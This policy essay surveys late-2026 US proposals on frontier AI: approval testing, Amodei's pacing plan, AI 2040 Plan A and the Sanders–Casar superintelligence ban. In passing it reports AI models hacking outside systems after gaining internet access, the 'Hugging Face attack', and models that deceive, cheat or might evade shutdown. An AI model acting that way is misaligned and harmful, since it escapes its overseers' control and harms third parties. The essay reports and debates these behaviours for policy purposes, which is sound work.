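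Testing is still useful, because it is much easier to prove that a model is dangerous than to prove that it is safe. If government experts get a model to break into a power company's computers on its third attempt, they can see the danger without a complete theory of AI safety. An approval law would work better if it listed the findings that justify a refusal than if it asked officials to certify that a model was safe. Such a law would miss unknown dangers, but so would every other proposal. To address the weakness of present tests, the FRONTIER Act lets verifiers improve their methods, and S. 2938 collects evidence before Congress decides on a licence. Both approaches are sensible, but neither would help officials who had to decide whether to approve M next spring.

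A staff shortage may be the most immediate obstacle. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that OpenAI's testing requirement would be effective only to the extent that CAISI had the people and tools to keep up with every frontier release. OpenAI proposes higher pay, faster hiring and temporary government jobs for industry experts, and it would start compulsory testing only once CAISI was ready. That sequence is reasonable, but somebody has to decide when CAISI is ready, and without a date in the law, compulsory testing could never start. Borrowing testers from industry would fill posts quickly but increase regulatory capture, since the testers might soon return to the companies they had tested.

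Gottheimer would rely on the NSA because private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances. The NSA has hackers, but it has less reason to employ people who study whether a model deceives its developer, and such people are scarce everywhere. A government that wanted to test for loss of control would have to hire and train them, whichever agency it chose.

### Prospects in the new Congress

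Sponsors will have to reintroduce any of these bills that do not pass before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Lieu wants the Kill Switch Act passed in the remaining weeks. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a vote by the full House in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By the end of November, he still had not signed on to Trahan's changes.

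From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump said in September that existing law gives the government adequate tools, which suggests he would veto new rules. Overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, or about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if everyone voted.

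Those numbers are high but not absurd, because Republicans have backed most of these bills. In September John Thune, then the Senate majority leader, and his fellow Republican Ted Cruz were also negotiating with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over a law that would impose a "duty of care", a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those steps and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators were also considering giving the federal courts a role when the government wanted to block a model. This would give companies some protection from a president who disliked them, which would answer one of the main objections to requiring approval.

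Supporters also have to agree on a single plan. S. 2938 gives the main role to the Energy Department, the FRONTIER Act to Commerce, the Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security and the American AI Security Act to the NSA. Different congressional committees oversee these agencies. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special House committee on AI to protect their own authority, Lau and colleagues report. Lieu, who becomes the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Some Democrats on the left would rather ban superintelligence than approve it one model at a time.

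Crowell & Moring expect the new majorities to press for safety legislation but consider its scope and timing uncertain under a divided government. Disclosure and outside audits are probably the easiest parts to pass. Democrat Sam Liccardo told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already support them. An emergency power to stop a model also has a fair chance of passing, since Republicans have co-sponsored several versions. A general requirement for approval before release has much less support and would probably have to wait for another president or a worse accident. Sponsors could try to attach a weaker measure to a defence or spending bill, which is harder for a president to veto. Lawmakers from both parties were already trying this in November with limits on chip exports.

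## The case for slowing development to an agreed pace

An approval regime deals with one model at a time, so a company could pass every test and still improve its models faster than anyone could learn what the new ones do. Supporters of pacing want to limit that speed. Some think superintelligence would be worth having and others think it would be hard to prevent, but they agree that society needs more time to prepare than competition allows.

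They also think no company can slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a game where each does better by pressing ahead whatever the other does, although both would prefer to hold back together. A developer that slows down by itself loses customers and researchers to its rivals, who may build the same system only slightly later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei writes that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He has also claimed that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by holding back the Mythos models.

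The comparison fits only companies that would welcome a joint slowdown. A company that wants to move fast whatever its rivals do would slow down only if a law required it.

### Why automated research makes this urgent

If people did all the research, safety teams and model builders would work at similar speeds. Recursive self-improvement could let the model builders pull ahead. Suppose a developer takes 180 days to build a model, and each new model halves the time needed to build the next. The second generation would take 90 days and the third 45, so a safety team that needs 60 days to examine each model would fall behind at the third. Any number of generations would take less than 360 days in total. Real research would not speed up so smoothly, since experiments take time and chips are scarce, but safety checks that work today could still become too slow within a year or two.

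The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, examined the evidence in August 2026 and found real but incomplete support for this worry. In one test, Anthropic's models improved performance on an open problem in AI safety by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar time, five to seven days. Using a simple model, METR forecasts that AI will be doing over 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. But as of August, Epoch AI, an independent research group, had seen no recent speed-up in general capabilities.

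METR later found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which strengthens the case for slowing development. This is compatible with Epoch's result if the acceleration appeared first in unreleased models, though METR's index may also overstate the gain.

If progress were faster, models could gain the ability to help design a virus before anyone had prepared a defence, or improve faster than a company's ability to monitor them. A company might also keep a model far stronger than anything the public could use, which would give it unusual economic or political power. IFP considers these risks plausible but hard to evaluate, and its most worrying scenario is a jump the size of Mythos every week or even every day.

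### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies published a short open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The number of signatories had grown from 1,134 to 1,324 by Willison's later count. Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Ilya Sutskever all signed, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

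The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026), but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Some were blunter in their own comments, including Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who feared an international race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together" (Deseret News, 2026).

Because so many people in the industry signed the letter, it is harder to dismiss the worry as ignorance of the technology. But as IFP points out, the letter doesn't explain what pacing would involve or defend its claims in any detail. People who disagree about almost every practical question could therefore sign it.

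### Amodei's three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack had convinced him that companies must slow the growth of AI capabilities. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He did not publish a calculation behind this forecast.

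He also answered an old objection to slowing down, that nobody knew what to do with the extra time. He thinks the objection was sound in 2023, when studying the models to learn about alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He thinks even an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. That depends on companies spending the time on safety, which a slowdown alone would not ensure.

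His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- **Democratic coordination.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress. Some of these agreements would be legally difficult without government support, since competition law restricts deals between rivals.
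- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators come first because an agreement to slow down is of little use if the parties can't tell who is keeping it. Amodei takes the idea of embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. An embedded evaluator could notice that a company had quietly started a new training run, which an outside auditor might miss if shown a finished model and prepared documents.

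Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and six METR researchers have had such access since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that evaluators are getting all the access an employee would have, because the companies also want to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic's redactions to METR's published evidence raise a further difficulty, because rivals need to learn enough from the evaluators to trust that Anthropic has slowed down without being able to copy its methods.

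Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, by Alberto, reports that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" and that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, also expressed support. But Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk also said research itself was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would leave recursive self-improvement almost untouched, because that takes place inside the companies.

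### The speed limit of November

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed turning some of this into law. He wanted to make the assessments, tests and evaluators compulsory, and he added two limits on speed. One is a waiting period, initially 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Safety work would probably be exempt, and an agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

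Amodei's other proposal would let an agency block the training or use of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He did not suggest values for the thresholds, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. On the same day, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed safeguards at a series of thresholds.

Anthropic adopted its own waiting period of only 14 days. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 internal security issues, which gives some idea of what extra time makes possible. But Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, where it said the purpose was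 to protect its model weights from theft. The delay may therefore be due as much to ordinary security needs as to a new policy of pacing.

### A delay until 2040

The most ambitious plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a research non-profit whose earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, described a race to superintelligence that ended in disaster. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Planned Obsolescence describes Plan A as essentially an arms control deal, in which the two countries regulate frontier AI jointly so that neither has to fear that the other is cutting corners.

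hardlyworking1, in *Executive summary*, sets out the order of events. Each country first declares its chips and data centres. The world then halts all new training runs, probably by restricting data centres to inference, which means running models that already exist. Training resumes after long negotiations. From then on, several companies in several countries approach superintelligence slowly and in the open, sharing "everything but the model weights", as Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the plan's authors, told Axios for Axios' *First look*.

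The halt is much less costly than it sounds, because companies could go on selling access to their current models during the inference-only stage. They would lobby hard against any plan to unplug their chips, so letting them keep running makes the halt easier to pass. The economy still changes greatly during the slowdown. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s.

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, gives reasons for preferring a treaty, Plan A, to the alternatives. Under one of these, Plan B, the United States builds a lead of at least a year and then uses it for alignment research. Marsh estimated, by judgement rather than from a model, that existential risks would be about half as likely under Plan A, because Plan B could end in war with China or put too much power in a few hands. He also thought Plan A was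 the least likely of the options to happen.

### What a pace limit would measure

| Limit on | What officials would need to know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Operations used in each run, checked against chips and data-centre records | Plan A's halt to new training runs |
| AI's share of research | How much research models do, and how much it speeds up progress | Thresholds for automated research, as IFP suggests |
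| Capability growth | Results on agreed tests over time | The growth clause in the SAFE draft |
| Interval between models | When a model finished training, and when it first worked on a successor | Amodei's 60 to 90 days |

Compute is the easiest of these to check because it depends on physical chips, but a fixed cap becomes less restrictive as research advances. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given result every year, then after three years a developer at the cap could get results that would take eight times as much compute today. Automated research could speed this up, which is why Plan A also tries to slow progress in algorithms.

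AI's share of research is harder to measure. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, but that figure measures lines of code, not decisions. A model that wrote only 20% of the code but chose every experiment would be much closer to running the laboratory. METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is more relevant, but METR calls it very uncertain.

A limit on capability growth, like the one in the SAFE draft, most directly addresses what people are worried about, but it needs a more reliable measure of capability than today's tests provide.

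Enforcing the waiting period requires little more than dates and reliable records of what each model did, which embedded evaluators could check. If each model must wait before helping to build the next, a 90-day wait allows about four steps a year, a 60-day wait six, and Anthropic's 14 days about 26. In the earlier example of halving development times, the 90-day rule would stop the runaway acceleration. But it does not limit the size of each step, and older models can keep working during the wait. Officials would still have to decide which models were "significantly" more capable, and a company could try to avoid the rule by making many improvements, each just too small to count.

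### Preparing without committing to a slowdown

IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies slowing AI now. It proposes an "if-then" version of pacing, in which analysts decide beforehand which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks. If a company crossed one of those thresholds, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff towards safety research or towards deploying existing AI more widely. Capabilities could still grow much faster than they do today.

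People who disagree about forecasts can still agree on a threshold in advance. Someone who expects AI research to stall can accept a threshold they think nobody will reach, and someone who fears an intelligence explosion gets a rule before it starts. The hard part is setting the threshold low enough to leave time to act.

In the meantime, IFP recommends 23 measures, chosen partly because they should be useful even if the danger never appears. Congress would require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research, and would give CAISI, the government's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year. CAISI would write guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and help lead a consortium on verification technology. The consortium would coordinate construction of a data centre whose activity outsiders could fully verify. The government would also strengthen defences against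 cyberattacks and engineered diseases, and use its AI dialogue with China to prepare joint guidelines.

Most of this is sensible even on sceptical assumptions. Better defences against disease would help in an ordinary epidemic, and a government that knows more about AI research is less likely to overreact, for example by banning data centres. The recommended tighter chip controls are more contentious. IFP wants a longer American lead so that the United States has time to manage the risks, but Marsh was unsure whether export controls help. They might weaken China and make it more willing to make a deal, but they might also strengthen the United States so that it sees less need for one.

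### Who would gain from a speed limit

Critics of licensing fear it would keep out smaller competitors, and Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, says the same of Amodei's plan. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) reproduces a more specific complaint, that model legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress defined frontier models as those trained with 10^25 operations, about 1% of what the largest models now use. That threshold could cover much smaller developers, although Amodei says he wants to regulate mainly frontier companies. A higher threshold would fix this problem without weakening the case for an agreed pace.

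Critics accuse Anthropic both of protecting its lead and of making its rivals wait so that it can catch up, but it cannot be both ahead and behind at once. Which companies a mandatory wait would help depends on the rule. If every developer waits 90 days after each new model, the gap between them stays roughly the same. Anthropic's own 14-day rule covers only models that advance the frontier, and a law written that way would burden the leader and help the companies just behind it. Neither rule would have much effect on a start-up that was years behind.

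Hot Air also objects that outside evaluators and Anthropic belong to the same AI safety movement, so the evaluators would be inspecting their friends. The opinion piece is hostile, but the conflict of interest would be real if companies chose their own evaluators. Amodei would allow government staff or licensed private bodies to do the evaluations, and a law could require an agency to assign the evaluators.

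### Stored-up chips and ideas

During a halt in training, factories can still make chips and researchers can still think of new methods. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, a developer that resumed training after two years could use four times as many chips as before, along with two years of untested methods. This might cause a larger and more sudden jump in AI capabilities than if training had never stopped.

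This is a serious objection to a halt that ends on a fixed date. It is weaker against Plan A, which calls for developers to scale up slowly after training resumes. IFP's plan to move chips to customer services would leave those chips available for training later, so it would need a similar limit on how fast companies could switch them back. A waiting period creates less of a backlog because training continues throughout.

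### Permanent or abandoned

A temporary limit could last indefinitely if nobody has decided how to lift it. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* makes this criticism of Plan A. The plan explains in detail how governments would monitor all computing and hold each other to the agreement, but it has no procedure for deciding what to allow next. If both countries had to approve each step, either could keep the limit in place by refusing. Negotiators could reduce that risk by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify raising the limit, though they would then face the same uncertainty about tests as any other regulator.

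Collapse seems at least as likely. Plan A rejects a permanent pause partly because it expects one to fall apart within a few years or decades. The plan itself has to survive three American presidential elections before 2040. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* adds that a president could not impose the plan alone. Companies own the laboratories and data centres, Congress controls the money, courts protect property, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. Amodei's waiting period is easier to imagine because Congress could pass it as an ordinary law.

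### Too slow for some and too fast for others

Mark Zuckerberg responded to the September essay by saying that laboratories should police themselves, without needing anyone's permission or forming a cartel. A cartel is a real risk, since companies that agree to limit progress may also agree to limit competition. Public rules enforced by an agency would be less open to that abuse than a private deal, but Zuckerberg also objects to needing an agency's permission.

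President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI, wins". That argument holds only if the winner can control what it has built, which Amodei doubts. Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that if Amodei really believed frontier AI could end humanity, he should not be running Anthropic. Amodei replies that others would build the technology anyway, so it matters who builds it and how carefully. China's state-run Global Times was also hostile, calling the essay, which supports keeping advanced chips from China, a "Cold War playbook". Yet that same month the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small part of what an agreed pace would require.

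Other critics think Amodei asks for far too little. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said that nothing in the November proposal would stop progress from "dramatically accelerating from where it is today", according to Common Dreams. His claim may be too strong, since a long enough wait would prevent the fastest acceleration. But Yoon is right that a company could keep speeding up for some time before a 60-day wait held it back.

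Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, object that scientists can't reliably tell how dangerous a future model will be. An agency that judged models case by case might therefore approve a dangerous one and give its developer an official safety endorsement. Their objection applies most to capability thresholds and least to a waiting period, which gives people time to study a model without requiring anyone to certify it.

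Senator Bernie Sanders opposes the goal of AI development as well as its speed. He compares it to speeding towards a cliff, where slowing down is not enough and "you hit the brakes". Amodei opposes a pause because he believes that authoritarian states might get ahead, that AI's benefits are great and that people can build it safely. His worry about authoritarian states would disappear if every country paused together, and thezvi wants him to say whether he would then support an indefinite pause.

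## The case for banning superintelligence

A speed limit still lets companies reach superintelligence. Supporters of a ban want governments to forbid it, either for good or until somebody can show that people would stay in control. Their case rests on four claims:

1. Nobody knows how to control an AI system that outdoes people at most intellectual work.
2. If control failed, people might never get a second attempt.
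3. The people building such systems admit that the danger is real.
4. Builders should therefore have to prove that a system is safe before they make it, and making it should be illegal until they do.

### Who disputes which claim

The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would lead to human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts from that argument but adds that governments would need to respond even if the chance of extinction were 10%.

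Sponsors of the American bill rely more on the break-ins of summer 2026. These include the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic and one at Meta, which acknowledged that one of its models had hacked another company after a misconfigured test gave the model internet access, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*. These cases show that companies can lose control of systems much weaker than superintelligence through ordinary mistakes. Properly isolated machines might have prevented some of them, so they don't show that control is impossible.

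Mark Zuckerberg rejects the first claim, saying that normal safety measures are enough. Dario Amodei thinks researchers could solve the problem with more time. Neither has shown a method that would work on a system smarter than its makers, so their dispute with supporters of a ban is mostly about whether anyone will find one before it is needed.

People who favour disclosure or testing tend to doubt the second claim because they expect to correct mistakes as they appear, as OpenAI did when it stopped the Hugging Face test runs. Supporters of a ban reply that a more capable system could hide what it was doing or block a shutdown. Senator Bernie Sanders compares the danger to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Those comparisons support strict regulation, but they do little to show that a failure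 would be final, because humanity recovered from Chernobyl and past pandemics. Experiments on weaker systems cannot settle whether a failure would be final either.

The third claim has the best evidence. Common Dreams reported that in the week Sanders announced his bill, Sam Altman said OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, also lists earlier promises by three companies. Meta said it would "stop development", OpenAI that it would "halt further development", and Anthropic that it would pause if its technology outpaced its safeguards. The office adds that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises. That is too harsh, since OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some work that August, but Anthropic had also dropped its pledge.

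President Trump is the most prominent person to deny the third claim. He told the United Nations in September that "we will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, though he seems to have meant AI in general. A subtler objection is that builders such as Altman admit there is a risk without agreeing that nobody should take it.

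The fourth claim is about fairness as much as danger. Representative Greg Casar, who wrote the bill with Sanders, says that advanced AI is less regulated than the average food truck and that no other industry decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. Opponents, including the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, say that those who would forbid research should have to justify doing so, because a ban would also harm people if it delayed a cure.

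*SHOULD WE BAN ARTIFICIAL SUPERINTELLIGENCE?* (Bhatti, 2025) describes a prohibition that would last until people can guarantee control. Engineers can't give that kind of guarantee for bridges or aircraft, so a rule that required one would be effectively permanent.

Some people accept all four claims but still oppose a ban by one country, because they expect another country to build the system anyway.

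### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. It proposes a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would last until scientists broadly agree that the work can be kept safe and under control, and until the project has "strong public buy-in".

*Superintelligence ban*, a page on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories, along with Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the businessman Richard Branson. Hinton has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20%. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Prince Harry. More than 100,000 people had signed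 by the end of 2025.

People can easily sign a text this short for different reasons. Bannon and Rice would probably disagree about who should enforce a ban and what else the government should control. The idea has supporters in more than one party, but the list of signatories can't be used to estimate how many people support it, because only those who already agreed had a reason to sign.

The prohibition would stay in force until both conditions were met, so a system that scientists agreed was safe would remain illegal if the public didn't want it. Under the second condition, superintelligence is therefore a political choice as well as a technical risk. The Statement doesn't specify who would decide that a consensus exists, how broad it must be, or which country's public has to agree.

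OpenAI's November promise not to build superintelligence at the cost of human control comes close to the first condition. The main difference is that under the Statement, work would stop until outsiders were satisfied, while OpenAI would continue until it ran into a problem it couldn't solve.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his bill on 3 September 2026, becoming the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He introduced it in the Senate on 23 September as S. 5493, and Casar introduced H.R. 10538 in the House a day later.

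The permanent ban would make it illegal to build superintelligence. It would also prohibit deploying, acquiring or distributing it, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, and owning or funding it, according to HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年*.

The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include evading shutdown, hacking without authorisation, deceiving people, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, and recursive self-improvement. This part would probably matter sooner, because superintelligence doesn't exist yet, but unless officials read the list narrowly, the law could outlaw some existing models, including those behind the summer's break-ins.

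The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which generally means systems trained with at least 10^25 operations. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, companies could not train, modify or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set safety rules. People could presumably keep using models already on sale. But as described, the bill would stop a company from retraining one of those models to fix a dangerous fault, unless it includes an exception.

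The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president, who would appoint the department's secretary. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty or shorten it by rushing through weak rules.

After the pause, a company would submit a plan before developing an advanced model and get final approval before releasing it. The department could order a dangerous system taken offline, altered or disabled. Oversight would start much earlier than under the MONITOR Act, because the government would see the plan before the training run began.

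A company that broke the law could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", meaning that a court or agency would permanently dissolve it. It could also forfeit assets and intellectual property. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

The new department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements against superintelligence, and the United States would use export controls for the same purpose. The domestic ban would take effect whether or not those agreements had been reached.

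### What changed between 3 and 23 September

The sponsors' first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, covered AI that could "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks. That wording would have banned AGI too. By 23 September the sponsors had narrowed the definition to AI that exceeds people across most domains, according to their release in Orlando Advocate, *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. On the day the first summary came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which Brockman said might be powerful enough to count as AGI.

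The penalties also became more precise. Under the summary, anyone who broke the law could go to prison. In the bill as introduced, the longest sentences are for company decision-makers and people outside companies who act recklessly, while other employees, such as engineers who followed orders, face a ten-year ban from the industry instead of prison.

The summary had the new agency supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, but the press release of the same day described systems with such abilities as banned. The introduced bill followed the stricter version in the press release.

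### Support and prospects

Several AI company employees endorsed the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome of the present course.

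But some people who take the danger seriously don't support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach". Democratic congressman Brad Sherman thinks an AI system may prove more dangerous than China or Russia. According to his office's *AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, he also thinks a pause is unlikely and would rather spend a few million dollars on defending against such a system.

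The bill was unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. After the Democrats won both chambers in November, Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of its original House sponsors, called for a pause, regulation and a ban to top the party's agenda "on day 1". Landes points out in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that these are three separate requests. A member of Congress might want the department without the pause, or the ban without either. Combining all three in one bill gives each of those members a reason to vote against it.

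### Permanent and conditional bans

The four claims support a conditional ban better than a permanent one. If builders must prove that their system is safe, a good enough proof should allow them to build it. A permanent ban requires a further claim, either that nobody will ever be able to prove such a system safe or that people shouldn't create something smarter than themselves even if they can control it. Scholz's support is closer to the conditional view, since he told the sponsors that a ban would be positive "for the foreseeable future".

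The legal difference between an unconditional ban and a conditional one is smaller than it sounds, because Congress can repeal any ban it passes. But repeal would normally take 60 votes in the Senate, so a minority of senators could keep a ban in place long after scientists agreed it was unnecessary. A conditional ban could instead end too early, because somebody has to judge whether the conditions hold, and a government that badly wanted the technology could choose people who would say they do.

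| Measure | What it would stop | How it would end |
|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Developing superintelligence | Proper safeguards in place, potentially after decades |
| The Act's ban | Superintelligence and systems with precursor abilities | A new law |
| The Act's pause | Training advanced models and releasing new ones | The new department staffed and its rules in force |
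| Data-centre moratorium | Building or upgrading AI data centres | New laws on AI safety, workers and local effects |

### Data centres are a different target

Sanders also proposed the moratorium in the table. He introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214) in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026, six months before the superintelligence bill. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced it with him.

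S. 4214 would stop all construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed certain laws. Those laws would have to require government approval of AI products before release, ensure that workers share in the economic gains, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or going ahead without local consent. One of them would have to expressly end the moratorium. The bill would also require quarterly public reports on every AI data centre, including its noise levels and wages.

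Most of these conditions have little to do with superintelligence. A company could meet them all by using clean power and union labour, then build a superintelligence in the new data centre if regulators approved it.

ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a worldwide prohibition on superintelligence, opposes stopping data centres only in the United States. Writing for the group in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, Leahy and Alfour argue that companies would instead put their money into better algorithms and the data centres they already have. They cite GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that may have cost about $43,000 to train and whose equivalent now costs about $73. Companies could also build data centres abroad.

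The American bill partly addresses the last point. It would ban exports of computing hardware for AI to any country without comparable laws, so an American company could not easily move its chips to the Gulf. The bill does not address the argument about algorithms, and the export ban would not affect chips that China designs and makes for itself.

Leahy and Alfour also call a domestic data-centre ban "unilateral disarmament". They distinguish superintelligence from its precursors, such as computing power and current AI models. In their view, a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence even if no other country does, because a system nobody can control threatens whoever builds it. Precursors have military, scientific and commercial uses, so Leahy and Alfour want limits on them to take effect only once enough countries have joined.

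That distinction also counts against the pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The Act's permanent ban on superintelligence fits ControlAI's position, but the pause would restrict American work on precursors without waiting for other countries. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory pause without an international agreement. Sanders could drop the pause and keep the ban, but companies could then develop anything short of superintelligence while officials wrote the rules.

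### Britain and Canada

ControlAI has taken its campaign to several parliaments. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules, but not a ban, on the most powerful AI systems. Some British lawmakers have since gone further. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, one told colleagues that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure, and that a sovereign country could not allow anyone to develop it.

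This argument suits a country that can't hope to win an AI race. On this view, lawmakers should treat superintelligence as a domestic security threat, whatever other countries decide. A British ban could have real effects because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. But its parent company could move the work to California, and a superintelligence built there would threaten Britain too.

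Connor Leahy told the Canadian House of Commons ethics committee that the most important step was to "fully arrest" the development of truly superintelligent AI, followed by sensible regulation of dual-use technologies (openparliament.ca). He thinks publicly acknowledging the risk would already help, because it would begin to stigmatise the work. He argues that the companies' openness makes this easier, since they advertise superintelligence as a goal and a government doesn't have to uncover a secret programme. But a ban might give companies a reason to stop talking about that goal.

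### What a ban would cost

Opponents such as ITIF argue that a ban would sacrifice medical and scientific progress and drive research abroad or underground.

Supporters reply that most of the progress doesn't need superintelligence. Casar says his bill would not pause all AI, and he hopes for medical breakthroughs from the systems it would still allow. Specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, have already helped biologists greatly. This is a good argument for the ban itself, but a weaker one for the pause and the rule on precursors, because those would also hold back the general models that scientists increasingly use.

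Whether a ban on superintelligence would save lives overall depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction. As a rough illustration, suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, so that each year of delay meant 30 million more deaths. A 10% chance of killing all 8 billion people equals 800 million deaths on average, about as many as 27 years of delay would cause. A ten-year ban that removed this risk would save far more lives than the 300 million lost to the delay. If the ban only reduced the risk from 10% to 9%, it would save 80 million lives on average, just over a quarter of the number lost.

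The assumptions are crude and leave out future generations, who would never exist if humanity died out. Counting them would favour caution much more strongly. But the example shows why supporters of a ban need to explain how the extra time would make superintelligence safer. It also shows why a permanent ban is harder to defend than a temporary one, since the benefits people forgo keep adding up.

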